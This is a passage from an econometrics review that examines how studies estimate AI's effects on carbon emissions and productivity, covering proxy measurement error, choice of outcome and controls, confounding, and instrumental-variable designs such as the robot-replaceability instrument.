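Controls can shrink the estimate further. If GDP per person and the other controls account for half of the remaining variation in true AI development but none of the measurement error, the share of variation that is real drops to 32 percent and the estimate to −0.16, even though the data and the true effect of −0.5 have not changed.

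Fixed effects help with measurement errors that stay the same over time. If a country's statistics always miss a fifth of its robots, the logarithm of the robot count is too low by the same amount every year, and the country constant absorbs the difference. The constant can't absorb the error if the missing fraction grows, for example because AI spreads fastest in services that a robot count ignores.

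Random measurement error shrinks estimates of curvature more than estimates of linear slopes. In a simple regression with normally distributed values and errors, it multiplies the coefficient on the squared term by the square of the share of the measure's variance that is real. If that share is 49 percent, the estimated coefficient is less than a quarter of its true size.

### Why other errors can produce either sign

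Random error pulls an estimate towards zero, so an author with a significant result can argue that the true effect is probably larger. That argument fails if the error is related to something else that affects the outcome. A robot count goes up when a country builds more car plants, even if its use of AI hasn't changed, and car plants affect emissions directly.

The formula needs one more term to allow for this. Let γ be the change in the outcome that goes with a one-unit change in the error, and suppose, for simplicity, that the error is still unrelated to true AI. Then:

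b = (real share × β) + (error share × γ)

The estimate is now a weighted average of the effect of AI and the effect of whatever else moves the proxy. If γ is zero, the formula reduces to the earlier one. The table shows what happens when the true effect of AI on emissions is −0.2, using the two real shares from the previous example.

| γ, the effect of what else moves the proxy | Estimate with 90 percent real variation | Estimate with 49 percent real variation |
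|---|---|---|
| +0.6 (factory expansion raises emissions) | −0.12 | +0.21 |
| 0 (random error) | −0.18 | −0.10 |
| −0.6 (industry shifts to cleaner products) | −0.24 | −0.40 |

When 90 percent of the variation is real, the estimated effect has the correct sign in every row. When 49 percent is real, the same true effect appears as an increase in emissions in one case and as a reduction twice its true size in another.

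Both cases are plausible for robots. Li and colleagues describe a version of the second, in which cities with a strong manufacturing base attract more robots and also start from a better position for cutting pollution. Patents, publications and digital indices have a similar problem with income and research capacity, which tend to rise together and affect both productivity and emissions. Controlling for the right variable can remove this error, but the researcher has to know which variable that is and measure it well. Luo and colleagues don't control for the size of manufacturing.

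### What happens when researchers swap proxies

The most direct way to test how much the choice of proxy matters is to replace one proxy with another in the same regression. The most informative example is Parteka and Kordalska's switch from patent counts to publication counts, because the two come from different activities and gave very different results.

Most robustness checks make a much smaller change. Luo and colleagues replace the stock of robots with the number installed each year, and their estimates keep the same signs and significance. This suggests that the results don't depend on which of the two robot counts they use, but both counts leave out the same kinds of AI. Schneider found that even the choice of robot data can influence the estimated effect on productivity.

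Yin and colleagues replace their main measure with four separate counts of GitHub projects, grouped by how often other users copied them. All four counts have positive coefficients for the share of renewable energy. Three are significant at the 1 percent level, but the count of the most-copied projects is significant only at the 10 percent level. Their main regressions leave out year effects because, they say, AI projects grew at fairly similar rates in the leading countries, so year effects would probably absorb too much of AI's influence. That suggests much of the variation in their measure is a trend that countries share. Without year effects, almost any count that grew during the 2010s could show a positive association with renewable energy, which also grew in many countries.

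None of these swaps compares robots with surveyed AI use, which would test the central assumption behind the robot studies.

### What a defensible measure would need

A defensible measure would record how much firms use AI, rather than AI inventions or purchases of machines that may not contain AI. It could be, for example, the share of working hours in which employees use AI, or AI spending per worker. The definition would have to be the same in every country and over time. When a new technology is added to the list, as generative AI was in 2025, the statistical office could publish that year's figure with and without it, so that researchers can separate a real increase from a change in the question.

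The measure also has to vary enough after the regression removes country and year averages. Researchers can check this if they have two measures of AI use whose errors are unrelated, such as a survey of firms and usage records from several providers. When both are expressed in the same units, their covariance estimates the variance of true AI use. Dividing it by the variance of one measure gives the share of that measure's variance that reflects true AI use. The calculation should use the variation that remains after fixed effects and controls, since two measures can agree closely on which countries use the most AI but hardly at all on where use is growing fastest.

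No direct measure of AI development yet covers dozens of countries over several decades. Researchers who need a long panel can still use robots or patents, provided they call the variable robots or patents, not AI. A study showing that countries with more industrial robots later had lower emissions would contribute to research on automation, and readers could judge how much it applies to AI.

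## The outcome measure and the control variables

Even with a perfect measure of AI, a researcher has to choose an outcome and decide which other variables to hold fixed. Either choice can reverse the sign of the result, because AI may make production cleaner and increase the amount produced.

### Five measures of environmental damage

Suppose AI cuts a country's emissions per unit of output by 2 percent and raises its output by 3 percent. Total emissions then rise by about 1 percent (0.98 × 1.03 = 1.0094). The table shows how five common outcomes change if population and biocapacity stay the same. The last two rows also assume that the country consumes everything it produces, that carbon makes up 60 percent of its ecological footprint, and that the rest of the footprint grows in line with output.

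| Outcome | Definition | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Total emissions | Tonnes of carbon dioxide a year | +0.9% |
| Emissions per person | Tonnes divided by population | +0.9% |
| Emission intensity | Tonnes divided by GDP | −2.0% |
| Ecological footprint | Area needed to supply what people consume and absorb their waste | +1.8% |
| Load capacity factor | Biocapacity divided by footprint | −1.7% (worse) |

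The reported improvement is only in emission intensity, although the climate responds to total emissions. *Industrial robots and carbon emission reductions in global value chains* refers to emission reductions in its title but uses emission intensity as its carbon variable. *Do Sectoral AI Adoption Rates Reduce Carbon Intensity?* names its outcome accurately, and its argument is about energy waste "for a given level of output".

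Emissions per person can also fall while the total rises. If each person emits 0.5 percent less but the population grows by 1 percent, total emissions go up by about 0.5 percent. Similarly, Rodríguez and Pena-Boquete (2013) point out in *Mishandling carbon intensities* that an inverted-U curve for emissions per person doesn't imply one for total emissions.

Luo and colleagues prefer the load capacity factor because it covers farmland, pasture, forests, fisheries and built-up land as well as carbon, and divides what nature can supply by what people demand from it. This breadth also makes a change in the ratio hard to interpret, because it can rise when people consume less or when the land becomes more productive, and it falls when the population grows.

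Luo and colleagues also use the ratio without taking logs, and in their data it ranges from 0.106 to 2.578. If the countries at these extremes each cut their footprint by 1 percent, the ratio would rise by about 0.001 in the lowest country and 0.026 in the highest. The regression therefore treats the same proportional improvement as 24 times larger in the country with more biocapacity relative to its footprint.

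### What happens when GDP is a control

Most of these regressions control for GDP. In the example, this means comparing countries with different amounts of AI but the same output, so the regression reports the 2 percent fall in emissions and leaves out the extra output. The full effect, with all variables in logs, is:

total effect of AI = b + c × d

Here b is the coefficient on AI with GDP held fixed, c is the coefficient on GDP, and d is the effect of AI on GDP. The example has b = −2, c = 1 and d = 3, which gives +1. A regression with GDP as a control estimates b and c but not d.

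*Examining the role of artificial intelligence, financial innovation, and green energy transition* (Majeed, Xie and colleagues, 2025), listed earlier among the reductions, shows how much can depend on d. It relates robot installations to the ecological footprint per person in 16 emerging countries between 2000 and 2023. The coefficients are −0.029 on robot installations and 0.337 on GDP per person. If a 1 percent increase in robot installations raises GDP per person by more than 0.086 percent, the footprint rises overall. The reported environmental benefit therefore disappears if doubling robot installations raises GDP per person by about 6 percent.

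Majeed and colleagues also hold fixed the share of energy from nuclear, hydro and other renewable sources, even though they argue that AI helps power grids absorb renewable energy. Their estimate may therefore leave out a benefit of AI as well as a harm. They describe the outcome as the log of global hectares per person, but its average of 9.643 would mean about 15,000 hectares per person, when actual footprints are a few hectares. Either the units or the description must be wrong.

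Danish and Khan (2025), in *Will artificial intelligence accelerate or delay the race*, don't control for GDP or energy use. In 20 OECD countries from 1994 to 2020, they find that more AI patents go with higher carbon dioxide emissions per person, whether a country's emissions are low, middling or high. One of their explanations is a rebound effect, in which AI raises productivity and thereby production and consumption. Their equation can capture that effect, which a GDP control would mostly remove. But their estimate also picks up economic growth unrelated to AI, and they use a different AI variable from Majeed and colleagues, so the missing GDP control is only one possible reason the two results differ.

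Luo and colleagues allow a cleaner comparison because they report the same regression with and without GDP. Adding GDP changes the coefficient on robots from −0.0391 to −0.0334 and the coefficient on the squared term from 0.0029 to 0.0027. The curve is U-shaped in both versions, but its turning point drops from roughly 850 robots in the entire country to about 460. At the average robot stock, the apparent benefit of a one-unit increase in log robots rises from about 0.010 to 0.012. We would expect a change in this direction if robots increase output and output harms the environment, although controlling for a genuine confounder could have the same effect.

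Some papers try to estimate the effect of AI through growth. *The dual environmental impact of AI technologies* (Ahmed, 2026) studies the ten largest economies and finds that AI lowers the load capacity factor, but the interaction between AI and economic growth has a positive coefficient. Ahmed interprets this as an indirect benefit of AI through growth. However, an interaction only shows whether the association between AI and the environment differs with growth. The indirect effect is the effect of AI on GDP multiplied by the effect of GDP on the environment (c × d), so estimating it requires a separate estimate of how much AI raises GDP.

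### Why controlling for energy use changes the question

Controlling for energy use causes a further problem because of how statisticians produce carbon dioxide data. As Itkonen (2011), in *Causal misspecifications in econometric models*, explains, the national figures in standard datasets are not measurements of what comes out of chimneys. Statisticians multiply the amount of each fuel a country uses by a fixed emission factor for that fuel, then add emissions from gas flaring and cement:

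emissions = (factor for oil × oil) + (factor for coal × coal) + (factor for gas × gas) + flaring and cement

Flaring and cement make up only about 1 percent of the total in Itkonen's data. Leaving them out, emissions equal total energy use multiplied by the average emissions per unit of energy, which Itkonen calls carbon intensity. (This differs from emission intensity, which divides by GDP.) In logs:

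c = e + a

where c is emissions, e is energy use and a is the carbon intensity of energy. This is true by definition in every country and year.

Itkonen applies the identity to research on the carbon Kuznets curve, the hypothesis that emissions first rise and then fall as a country gets richer. An influential study of France by Ang (2007) estimated this equation, in which y is the log of GDP per person:

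c = β0 + β1e + β2y + β3y² + u

Replacing c with e + a and rearranging gives:

a = β0 + (β1 − 1)e + β2y + β3y² + u

The coefficients on income are identical in both equations. With energy use held fixed, emissions can change only if the fuel mix changes, so the regression estimates how income relates to the carbon intensity of energy. It leaves out the possibility that richer countries emit more because they use more energy.

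That omission is large. Itkonen calculates that France's shift to cleaner fuels would have cut emissions by 60 percent between 1960 and 2006 if energy use had stayed constant, while the growth in energy use would have raised them by 150 percent if the fuel mix had stayed constant. Together, the two changes left emissions at roughly their 1960 level.

The full effect of income includes the effect of income on energy use, written e′:

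full effect = β2 + 2β3y + β1e′

If richer countries use more energy, omitting the last term makes growth look better for the climate than it is, and makes emissions appear to peak at too low an income. Ang's estimates are β1 = 2.25, β2 = 31.11 and β3 = −1.67, which put the peak at 9.31 on the log income scale. If each 1 percent of income growth raised energy use by 0.5 percent, the peak would move to 9.65, an income 40 percent higher. Itkonen (2012), in *Problems estimating the carbon Kuznets curve*, concludes that studies of this kind underestimate the need for climate policy.

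Jaforullah and King (2017) partly disagree in *The econometric consequences of an energy consumption variable*, showing that Itkonen's conclusions depend on the assumed relationship between energy use and income. In the formula above, if energy use levels off as a country gets richer, e′ is zero and the bias disappears, and if energy use falls, the bias reverses. But they also object more broadly to including energy use, arguing that it can make the other coefficients unstable enough to change their size and even their sign, and illustrate this with data for seven countries. *The Carbon Kuznets Curve* describes separate statistical problems with trending data in research on this curve.

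The same algebra applies to AI. Suppose the 2 percent fall in emissions per unit of output comes entirely from saving energy, with no change in the fuel mix. Regressions with different controls would then give different estimates, all of them correct, because they measure different effects. The estimated change in emissions would be a rise of about 1 percent with no control for GDP or energy use, a fall of 2 percent with GDP held fixed, and zero with energy use held fixed.

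Controlling for energy use can bias the estimated effect of AI in either direction, because it hides both the electricity that data centres use and any electricity that AI saves in factories and buildings. Al-Nafrah's index of energy variables raises this problem, as does *Drivers of carbon emissions in the era of artificial intelligence* (2026), which models Japanese emissions using AI, energy consumption and economic growth together. *The two sides of the Environmental Kuznets Curve* (2022) points out that researchers still use the term "environmental Kuznets curve" for results that hold energy use fixed, so readers can't tell from the name whether a result does so.

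### When these controls are justified

The main argument for including GDP is that it is a confounder. Rich countries can afford more robots and differ from poor ones in many other ways that affect emissions. Leaving GDP out can bias the estimate as badly as including it. *Climate policy portfolios that accelerate emission reductions* (2026) controls for GDP per person to account for a country's stage of development. That is fairly safe when the question is whether a climate ministry or an advisory body lowers emission intensity, because neither is likely to change GDP much.

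The argument is weaker for AI because many researchers expect AI to raise GDP. If it does so during the sample, controlling for GDP can remove part of AI's effect along with the bias. Gonzales uses growth regressions to try to measure AI's effect on GDP. One compromise is to control for each country's GDP from before the sample begins and let its influence vary by year, since country constants would otherwise absorb it. Researchers can also report results with and without a control for current GDP, as Luo and colleagues do.

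Holding GDP fixed is reasonable if the question is whether AI reduces the emissions from a given amount of output, but the comparison can still be misleading. A country that grew as fast as its neighbour with much less AI must have had some other source of growth, perhaps a mining boom. If mining also raised its emissions, the country with more AI will look cleaner for a reason that has nothing to do with AI.

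The case for controlling for energy use is weaker still. Itkonen notes that researchers who include it give little justification beyond a brief mention of omitted variables. The survey *Economic activity and climate change* (2022) describes energy use as the channel through which economic activity causes pollution, which is a reason to leave it out when estimating a total effect. Including it makes sense only when the question is about the fuel mix.

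More sophisticated methods don't solve the problem. *The global diffusion of artificial intelligence exposes an efficiency–transformation gap* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies 69 countries with double machine learning, which uses flexible algorithms to predict both AI and the outcome from the controls, then relates the parts of each that the controls don't predict. It finds that AI is associated with better scores for clean energy but not for climate action. The controls include carbon dioxide emissions per person and the share of clean energy. If AI improved climate action by lowering emissions per person, this procedure would remove much of that improvement before estimating the effect. The algorithm can fit complicated relationships, but the researcher has to decide which variables are confounders and which are results of AI.

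### Where the emissions count

National carbon statistics assign emissions to the country where the fuel is burned. Suppose a German insurer runs an AI system in an Irish data centre that uses electricity from an Irish gas plant. A business survey would record the AI use in Germany, while the emissions would count as Irish. A regression using these data would include the added emissions in Ireland's total but not the AI use that caused them. If an American company developed the system, a patent count would place the AI in a third country.

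Moving production abroad causes a similar error. As Rodríguez and Pena-Boquete explain, a rich country can keep consuming the same goods while its own production gets cleaner, because other countries now make the polluting ones. They add that the evidence on how much trade affects emissions is incomplete. Suppose a company closes its steelworks in an OECD country, imports steel instead, and automates its remaining factories. That country now has more robots and lower emissions. A study limited to OECD countries would count the reduction but miss the increase elsewhere if the imported steel is made outside the OECD.

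Consumption-based measures, including the ecological footprint, assign environmental impacts to the people who use the final product. In principle this works for traded goods such as steel, but it works less well for AI services unless there are records of which country's users each data centre serves. Studies of individual plants can sometimes use pollution measured on site, but they still miss emissions that move elsewhere.

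### Output per hour and total factor productivity

Productivity studies face a similar choice. Output per hour can rise because workers have more equipment or because the economy gets more from the same equipment and labour. Total factor productivity (TFP) is meant to capture only the second. In the standard calculation:

growth in output per hour = TFP growth + capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour

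If capital's share of income is one third and companies buy enough servers and robots to raise capital per hour by 6 percent, output per hour grows by 2 percent even if TFP doesn't grow. A study of output per hour would then find an effect of AI, but a study of TFP would not. Controlling for capital in a regression of output per hour is much like switching to TFP.

Both measures also miss some of the investment that AI requires. National accounts count much software as investment, including software that companies write for themselves, but they leave out most spending on retraining staff and reorganising work. As a result, measured productivity first dips and later rises above its starting point, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

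In an invented economy, 100 workers each produce one unit of output. For three years, five of them reorganise work around AI instead of making goods. Each year of reorganisation adds one unit to output in every later year.

| Year | Goods from ordinary work | Gain from earlier reorganisation | Measured output | Output including reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 95 | 0 | 95 | 100 |
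| 2 | 95 | 1 | 96 | 101 |
| 3 | 95 | 2 | 97 | 102 |
| 4 | 100 | 3 | 103 | 103 |

Measured productivity falls by 5 percent in the first year, although the workers are as productive as before, because some of what they make is left out of the statistics. In year 4 the error reverses for TFP. The extra three units are a return on the earlier reorganisation, but they are counted as TFP growth because that investment was never recorded.

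A study that covers only the first years of adoption could therefore find that AI lowers productivity, and one that covers only the later years could overstate its effect on TFP. Year effects don't correct for this because countries adopt AI at different times. The dip also distorts emission intensity. If emissions stay the same while measured output falls by 5 percent, emission intensity appears to rise by about 5 percent.

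Parteka and Kordalska found almost no association between AI patents and productivity growth in data ending in 2016. The J-curve could explain this, but so could AI having no effect on productivity. Telling the two explanations apart would require data on how much companies spent on training and reorganisation, or evidence that productivity later rose more in the countries that had adopted AI earlier.

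## Confounding, reverse causation and outside instruments

Countries that develop more AI could have cleaner or more productive economies even if AI had no effect on pollution or productivity. A confounder may drive both AI development and these outcomes. Causation may also run backwards, with productive countries buying more AI. Or there may be selection, where the countries and firms that adopt AI differ from the rest in ways that would have made them successful anyway. A valid instrument avoids all three problems, but valid instruments are rare.

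### Shared drivers

Factors other than income could also drive both AI development and good outcomes. Good universities train both the people who build AI systems and the people who run efficient factories, and competent governments can carry out an AI strategy and enforce environmental law.

A simple formula gives the size of the error from leaving such a driver out. Suppose the outcome depends on AI and one confounder:

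outcome = β × AI + λ × confounder + other influences

If the regression omits the confounder, the coefficient on AI in a large sample is:

b = β + λ × δ

Here δ is the slope from a regression of the confounder on AI, with the same constants and controls. The extra term, λ × δ, is the omitted-variable bias. It is zero only if the confounder has no effect on the outcome or is unrelated to AI.

Suppose the confounder is a carbon price, and each extra euro per tonne cuts emissions by 0.2 percent (λ = −0.2). Countries that add one more robot per 1,000 workers than average also raise their carbon price by 5 euros more than average (δ = 5). The bias is −0.2 × 5 = −1 percent. If the true effect of one more robot per 1,000 workers is to raise emissions by 0.4 percent, the regression shows a fall of 0.6 percent. Adding a rough measure of climate policy that removes 60 percent of the bias would bring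 the estimate to zero. A researcher with no control would therefore conclude that robots cut emissions, one with the rough control that they have no effect, and one with a perfect control that they raise emissions.

The direction of the bias can also depend on the proxy for AI. When an economy shifts from manufacturing to services, its emissions usually fall. AI use as measured by surveys tends to rise at the same time, because service firms are heavy users of AI software, so AI appears to lower emissions. If the proxy is robots, the same shift makes AI appear to raise emissions, because a country with fewer factories needs fewer robots.

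### What fixed effects leave in

Whether country and year constants remove climate policy as a confounder depends on when countries adopt it and how evenly it affects them.

| Climate policy | Which constant removes it |
|---|---|
| A carbon tax at the same rate throughout the sample | Country |
| An international rule that affects all countries equally | Year |
| An international rule that hits coal-dependent countries harder | Neither |
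| A coal phase-out that some countries begin during the sample | Neither |

The last two rows are a serious problem for studies of AI because governments often act on AI and climate in the same years. Germany, for example, published its national AI strategy in 2018 and passed its Climate Protection Act in 2019. A regression can't separate the effects of the two on German emissions in the 2020s unless it includes a good measure of climate policy.

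Some researchers add a separate straight-line trend for each country, which removes the effect of any policy that tightens steadily. But robot stocks tend to rise steadily too, so the trends remove much of the variation in AI.

### When the outcome drives AI

Higher productivity can cause a country to buy more robots. One reason is that productive workers earn higher wages, which make it more profitable to replace workers with machines (Almeida and Sequeira, 2023, *Robots at work*).

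This can create an association from nothing. Suppose AI has no effect on productivity, but productivity affects AI:

AI = 0.5 × productivity + other influences on AI

Suppose a one-unit rise in productivity raises AI by 0.5 units, but AI has no effect on productivity. If productivity and the other influences on AI are unrelated and each have a variance of 1, the covariance of AI and productivity is 0.5 and the variance of AI is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. A regression of productivity on AI then gives a coefficient of 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4, although the true effect is zero. Fixed effects don't help if a country buys more AI in the years when its productivity rises faster than usual.

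For emissions, the bias could go either way. A government with severe air pollution might pay for AI to manage its power grid, which would make AI look harmful. A country that already has a modern, clean grid might find AI easier to install, which would make AI look beneficial.

### Selection among British firms

*Does Artificial Intelligence benefit UK businesses?* (Hainsworth, 2023) gives a sense of how large selection effects may be. It used official survey data on 457 firms with records for every year from 2015 to 2019. Firms that used AI had 35 percent higher turnover per employee, after controlling for size, industry and cloud computing. The coefficient is 0.3 in logs with a standard error of 0.1, so the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 10 to 65 percent.

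Hainsworth writes that this figure overstates the effect of AI, because an innovative culture and good management probably make firms both more productive and more likely to adopt AI. Firms that used AI were also bigger. In a larger sample of 6,468 firms from 2019, they had 1,765 employees on average, compared with 318 for non-users. When Hainsworth dropped the firms with the highest turnover from the panel, the coefficient fell to 0.2 and was significant only at the 10 percent level.

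The data also make it impossible to tell whether AI use or high productivity came first. The survey asked about AI only in 2019, so Hainsworth assumed that firms using AI that year had used it since 2015. A firm that was already highly productive in 2015 and bought its first AI system in 2019 therefore counts as a productive AI user from 2015 on. Because the AI variable never changes within a firm, adding firm constants would make its effect impossible to estimate.

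Firms' use of cloud computing does change over time, so its coefficient is some indication of how firm constants might change the AI estimate. Cloud users are about 22 percent more productive without firm constants, but the difference is only 0.2 percent, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points, once firm and year constants are included. Hainsworth warns that the AI result might vanish in the same way. The abstract concludes that AI adoption has no statistically significant effect, but that conclusion comes from a regression on the use of "big data", whose correlation with AI use is only 0.31.

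Countries also choose when to invest in AI. If governments that expect the largest gains invest first, even an accurate estimate for those countries would be too high for the rest.

### How an instrument works

The ideal instrument is a lottery. If a foundation gave robot subsidies to countries at random, winners and losers would start with the same climate policies, schools and growth prospects on average, so later differences between them would come from the subsidy or from chance.

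The calculation has three steps:

1. Measure how much the instrument changes AI. Winners end up with 2 more robots per 1,000 workers than losers. Economists call this the first stage.
2. Measure how much the instrument changes the outcome. Winners' emissions are 1 percent lower.
3. Divide the second number by the first. Each robot cuts emissions by 1 / 2 = 0.5 percent.

When they include controls, researchers usually use two-stage least squares. They predict each country's AI development from the instrument and the controls, then regress the outcome on the predicted values and the controls instead of the actual values. With one instrument, this gives the same answer as the division.

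The method needs an instrument that changes AI use. Researchers check this with the first-stage F-statistic, which should be above about 10 by a common rule of thumb. The instrument must also have no other connection with the outcome, and no test can fully confirm that. If the effect of AI varies, the instrument must also change AI use in the same direction everywhere (monotonicity). The result is then an average effect for those whose AI use the instrument changed, which may differ from the effect on everyone else.

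A small violation can do a lot of damage. If the instrument also affects the outcome directly, the estimate becomes:

estimate = β + (direct effect of the instrument / first stage)

Suppose lottery winners also receive cheap solar panels that cut emissions by 0.6 percent. Since winning adds 2 robots per 1,000 workers, the estimate is then off by −0.6 / 2 = −0.3 percent per robot. If winning added only 0.2 robots per 1,000 workers, the error would be −3 percent per robot.

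### AI adoption elsewhere

Countries don't adopt robots at random, so researchers look for variation in adoption that is close to random. One candidate is the variation predicted by robot adoption in other countries. This assumes that when French and Japanese firms buy robots in the same years, they are responding to better or cheaper robots, not to anything else that affects French productivity or emissions. The assumption fails if the countries share other shocks, such as a slump in car sales or a common climate policy.

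In a country panel with year effects, the simplest version of this instrument, the average AI figure for all other countries, doesn't work. That average equals the total for all countries minus the country's own figure, divided by the number of other countries. The year effects absorb the total, leaving only the country's own figure with its sign reversed and its scale changed. The instrumented estimate is therefore identical to the ordinary one if the panel has the same countries every year. Researchers can avoid this by giving more weight to neighbours or trading partners, but those are the countries most likely to share other shocks.

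A similar approach has produced conflicting results for firms. *Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Econometric Identification* (2026) covers 11,482 firms in 23 countries and uses the spread of AI in a firm's industry and region as an instrument. With fixed effects, AI adoption is associated with a 19 percent gain in productivity. With the instrument, the average gain is "near zero", which the paper attributes to strong firms being more likely to adopt AI. But the paper also says that fixed effects exaggerate the gain nearly fivefold, which would imply a true gain of about 4 percent. By contrast, *Artificial intelligence and firm-level productivity* (Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer, 2023), which uses a survey of German firms, found instrumented estimates considerably larger than the ordinary ones.

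Stronger firms being more likely to use AI can't explain the German result, since correcting for that should lower the estimate. The instruments may have changed AI use in firms that benefited unusually strongly from it, or corrected for random measurement error, which shrinks ordinary estimates. They may also have been directly connected to productivity.

### Shift-share exposure

A shift-share instrument combines a country's industrial structure with trends in each industry elsewhere:

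exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of the country's work × robot growth in that industry elsewhere)

Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021), in *Robots at Work?*, calculate that between 1993 and 2007 the number of robots per million hours worked rose by a cross-country average of 8.07 in transport equipment and 1.21 in food manufacturing. If we use these as the trends, a country with 8 percent of its working hours in transport equipment and 2 percent in food has an exposure of 0.08 × 8.07 + 0.02 × 1.21 = 0.67. A country with 1 percent in transport equipment and 9 percent in food has an exposure of 0.19. The instrument therefore predicts more robots in the first country, whatever its government or firms decide.

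This design can be valid if countries' industry shares are unrelated to other causes of changes in the outcome, or if the industry trends are as good as random and spread over many industries. Both conditions are doubtful for robots. Outside the car industry, robot density rose by 3.34 in chemicals and by less than 2 in every other industry, so the instrument largely measures the size of the car industry. Countries that make many cars also faced new emission standards and competition from cheaper producers in these years. Researchers have also used shift-share designs to study US emissions, where regions with many car plants raise the same concern.

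### Graetz and Michaels on replaceable tasks

*Robots at work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018), the best-known study of this kind, covers 14 industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. It concluded that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour. Schneider explains that this figure comes from a calculation that labour productivity would have been 5.1 percent lower on average without the additional robots.

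Graetz and Michaels's main instrument measures how easily robots could replace workers in each industry. They marked the occupations in the US census whose titles matched a task that robots perform, such as welding, painting or packing, then calculated the share of each industry's working hours in 1980 that went to these occupations. Robots were still rare in 1980, so later robot use can't have affected this share.

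The assumption is that, without robots, industries with many replaceable jobs would have had the same productivity growth as industries with few. In the World Economic Forum article *How much do robots affect jobs and productivity?* (2015), Graetz and Michaels report no significant relationship between replaceability and productivity growth before industries adopted robots. This supports the assumption, but it can't rule out causes that appeared later, such as the growth of imports from China and eastern Europe after 1993.

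The instrument has the same value for a given industry in every country, so researchers who use it can't include industry constants, which would absorb it. If the controls miss a lasting difference in growth between industries, such as car making and education, that difference can end up in the estimated effect of robots.

### The estimate in industries that use robots

Bekhtiar and colleagues re-examined Graetz and Michaels's result using the code the pair had shared. They found that robot density rose by 1.8 robots per million hours in manufacturing and mining, but by only 0.03 in agriculture, construction, utilities and education. The original regression therefore partly compares factories with farms and schools.

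The way Graetz and Michaels measured robot adoption adds to this problem. They ranked all country-industry pairs by their increase in robot density and used the percentile rank, because a few pairs had enormous increases. In an early version of their paper, Bekhtiar and colleagues note that the median pair gained 0.087 more robots per million hours than the pair at the 5th percentile, while the pair at the 95th percentile gained 7.823 more than the median. The ranking treats these two gaps as equal. It reduces noise, though. Without it, the instrument's F-statistic falls from above 30 to about 5 or less, which makes the instrument too weak by the usual standard.

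The table shows the results in the revised version of the paper when Bekhtiar and colleagues keep only manufacturing and mining. Each coefficient is the difference in the growth of log output per hour over the whole period between the pairs with the largest and smallest increases in robots. All regressions control for trade and the age of the workforce, and standard errors are in brackets.

| Method | All 14 industries | Manufacturing and mining |
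|---|---|---|
| Least squares with country constants | 0.657 (0.242) | 0.325 (0.202) |
| Adding industry constants | 0.332 (0.226) | 0.490 (0.361) |
| Replaceability instrument | 1.207 (0.312) | 0.614 (0.294) |

Instrumenting halves the estimate. The new estimate is still positive and significant at the 5 percent level, but its rough 95 percent interval runs from 0.04 to 1.19, or from almost no effect to nearly the full-sample estimate. The estimate for total factor productivity falls less, from 0.905 to 0.716.

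The instrument also raises the estimate in both samples. If reverse causation were the main problem, a valid instrument should lower the estimate. Measurement error in robot adoption could explain the increase, but so could other differences between industries, especially in the full sample, where adding industry constants halves the least squares estimate.

The annual contribution of robots to growth falls by less than the coefficient, from 0.36 to about 0.25 percentage points. Like Graetz and Michaels, Bekhtiar and colleagues calculate this contribution from a least squares estimate with country and industry trends, not from the instrumented estimate. The 0.36 figure therefore doesn't depend on the replaceability assumption, but it also lacks the protection against reverse causation that the instrument is supposed to provide. With the full-sample instrumented estimate of 1.207, productivity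 would have been 13.5 percent lower without robots, an effect Bekhtiar and colleagues consider unreasonably large.

The result also depends on the choice of controls. In the first version, which left out mining, adding controls for the age of the workforce raised the instrumented estimate from 0.210 to 0.616. Controlling for age makes sense, since a shortage of middle-aged workers can encourage automation and may also affect productivity. But if the instrument were unrelated to everything else that affects productivity, adding a control should hardly change the estimate. Bekhtiar and colleagues took the large change as a sign that other, unmeasured differences between industries may still matter.

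Graetz and Michaels's second instrument, which did worse, was how much of each industry's work involved reaching and handling, which robots are good at. More of this work is associated with more robots across all industries but with fewer within manufacturing, which makes no sense if the work is a cause of robot adoption and violates monotonicity. The instrument's coefficient is 4.424 for productivity and −4.466 for robots. Dividing the first by the second gives −0.99, so robots appear to reduce productivity. In one version the F-statistic was 10.6, high enough to pass the usual test for weak instruments.

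### Did the effect fade after 2007?

Almeida and Sequeira extended the analysis to 25 countries and 13 industries, using the replaceability instrument and newer data. They found that moving from the smallest to the largest increase in robot density raised productivity growth by 5.6 to 8.4 percentage points in 1997–2007, but by only 1.3 to 2.8 in 2008–2017. In each range, the lower figure comes from least squares and the higher one from the instrument. When they excluded the hours of the self-employed, the decline was smaller, from 5.7–10.1 to 2.7–4.8 percentage points.

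Almeida and Sequeira suggest that newer robots may be what economists call "so-so" technologies, which replace workers without raising productivity much. The financial crisis is another possible explanation. Bekhtiar and colleagues found much lower estimates when they included 2008 and 2009, which they attribute to the crisis. Their instrumented estimate for 2010–2015, scaled to the length of the earlier period, is 0.749, slightly higher than the earlier 0.614. But its standard error is 0.562, so the data are consistent with a large decline, no decline or an increase.

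### What the robot debate implies for country panels

The finding that robots raised productivity between the mid-1990s and 2007 has held up fairly well in this debate, but the estimated size of the effect has not. Schneider finds at best a small boost across the wider literature.

Graetz and Michaels also had advantages that most country studies of AI lack. Their instrument came from data older than the robots they studied. They could also compare industries within the same country, so a national recession or a change of government affected both sides of the comparison. A regression with one observation per country and year can't compare industries this way, so it has to rely on controls for every national policy that changed along with AI.

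The few outside instruments in country studies are open to similar objections. Gonzales uses scientific publications cited in patents, which is a valid instrument only if a country's research strength affects growth through AI alone. Research strength probably also helps other industries, such as pharmaceuticals.

Bekhtiar and colleagues dropped the units that barely use the technology, and researchers could easily run the same check on country panels. On Luo and colleagues' log scale, going from zero robots to 10 is as large a change as going from 1,000 to about 11,000. Ten robots can't have had much effect on a country's environment, but they can have a large influence on the coefficient.

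Many country studies have no outside instrument and rely on past values of their own variables instead. A confounder that lasts for years, such as a long climate programme, also affects those past values.

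## Past values as instruments

Past values of AI or of the outcome can replace an outside instrument only if the influences omitted from the regression don't persist from year to year. Climate policy, industrial change and most other likely confounders do persist.

### Last year's AI in place of this year's

The simplest version replaces this year's measure of AI with last year's, on the grounds that this year's emissions can't have caused last year's robot purchases. The practice is also common outside research on AI. In *Lagged Explanatory Variables and the Estimation of Causal Effect*, Bellemare, Masaki and Pepinsky (2017) counted 77 articles in prominent political science journals in 2014 that used lagged explanatory variables. Of these, 54 either cited endogeneity as the reason or gave no reason.

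The carbon price example from the previous section shows the problem. Suppose the confounder partly carries over from year to year:

outcome(t) = β × AI(t) + λ × confounder(t) + other influences(t)

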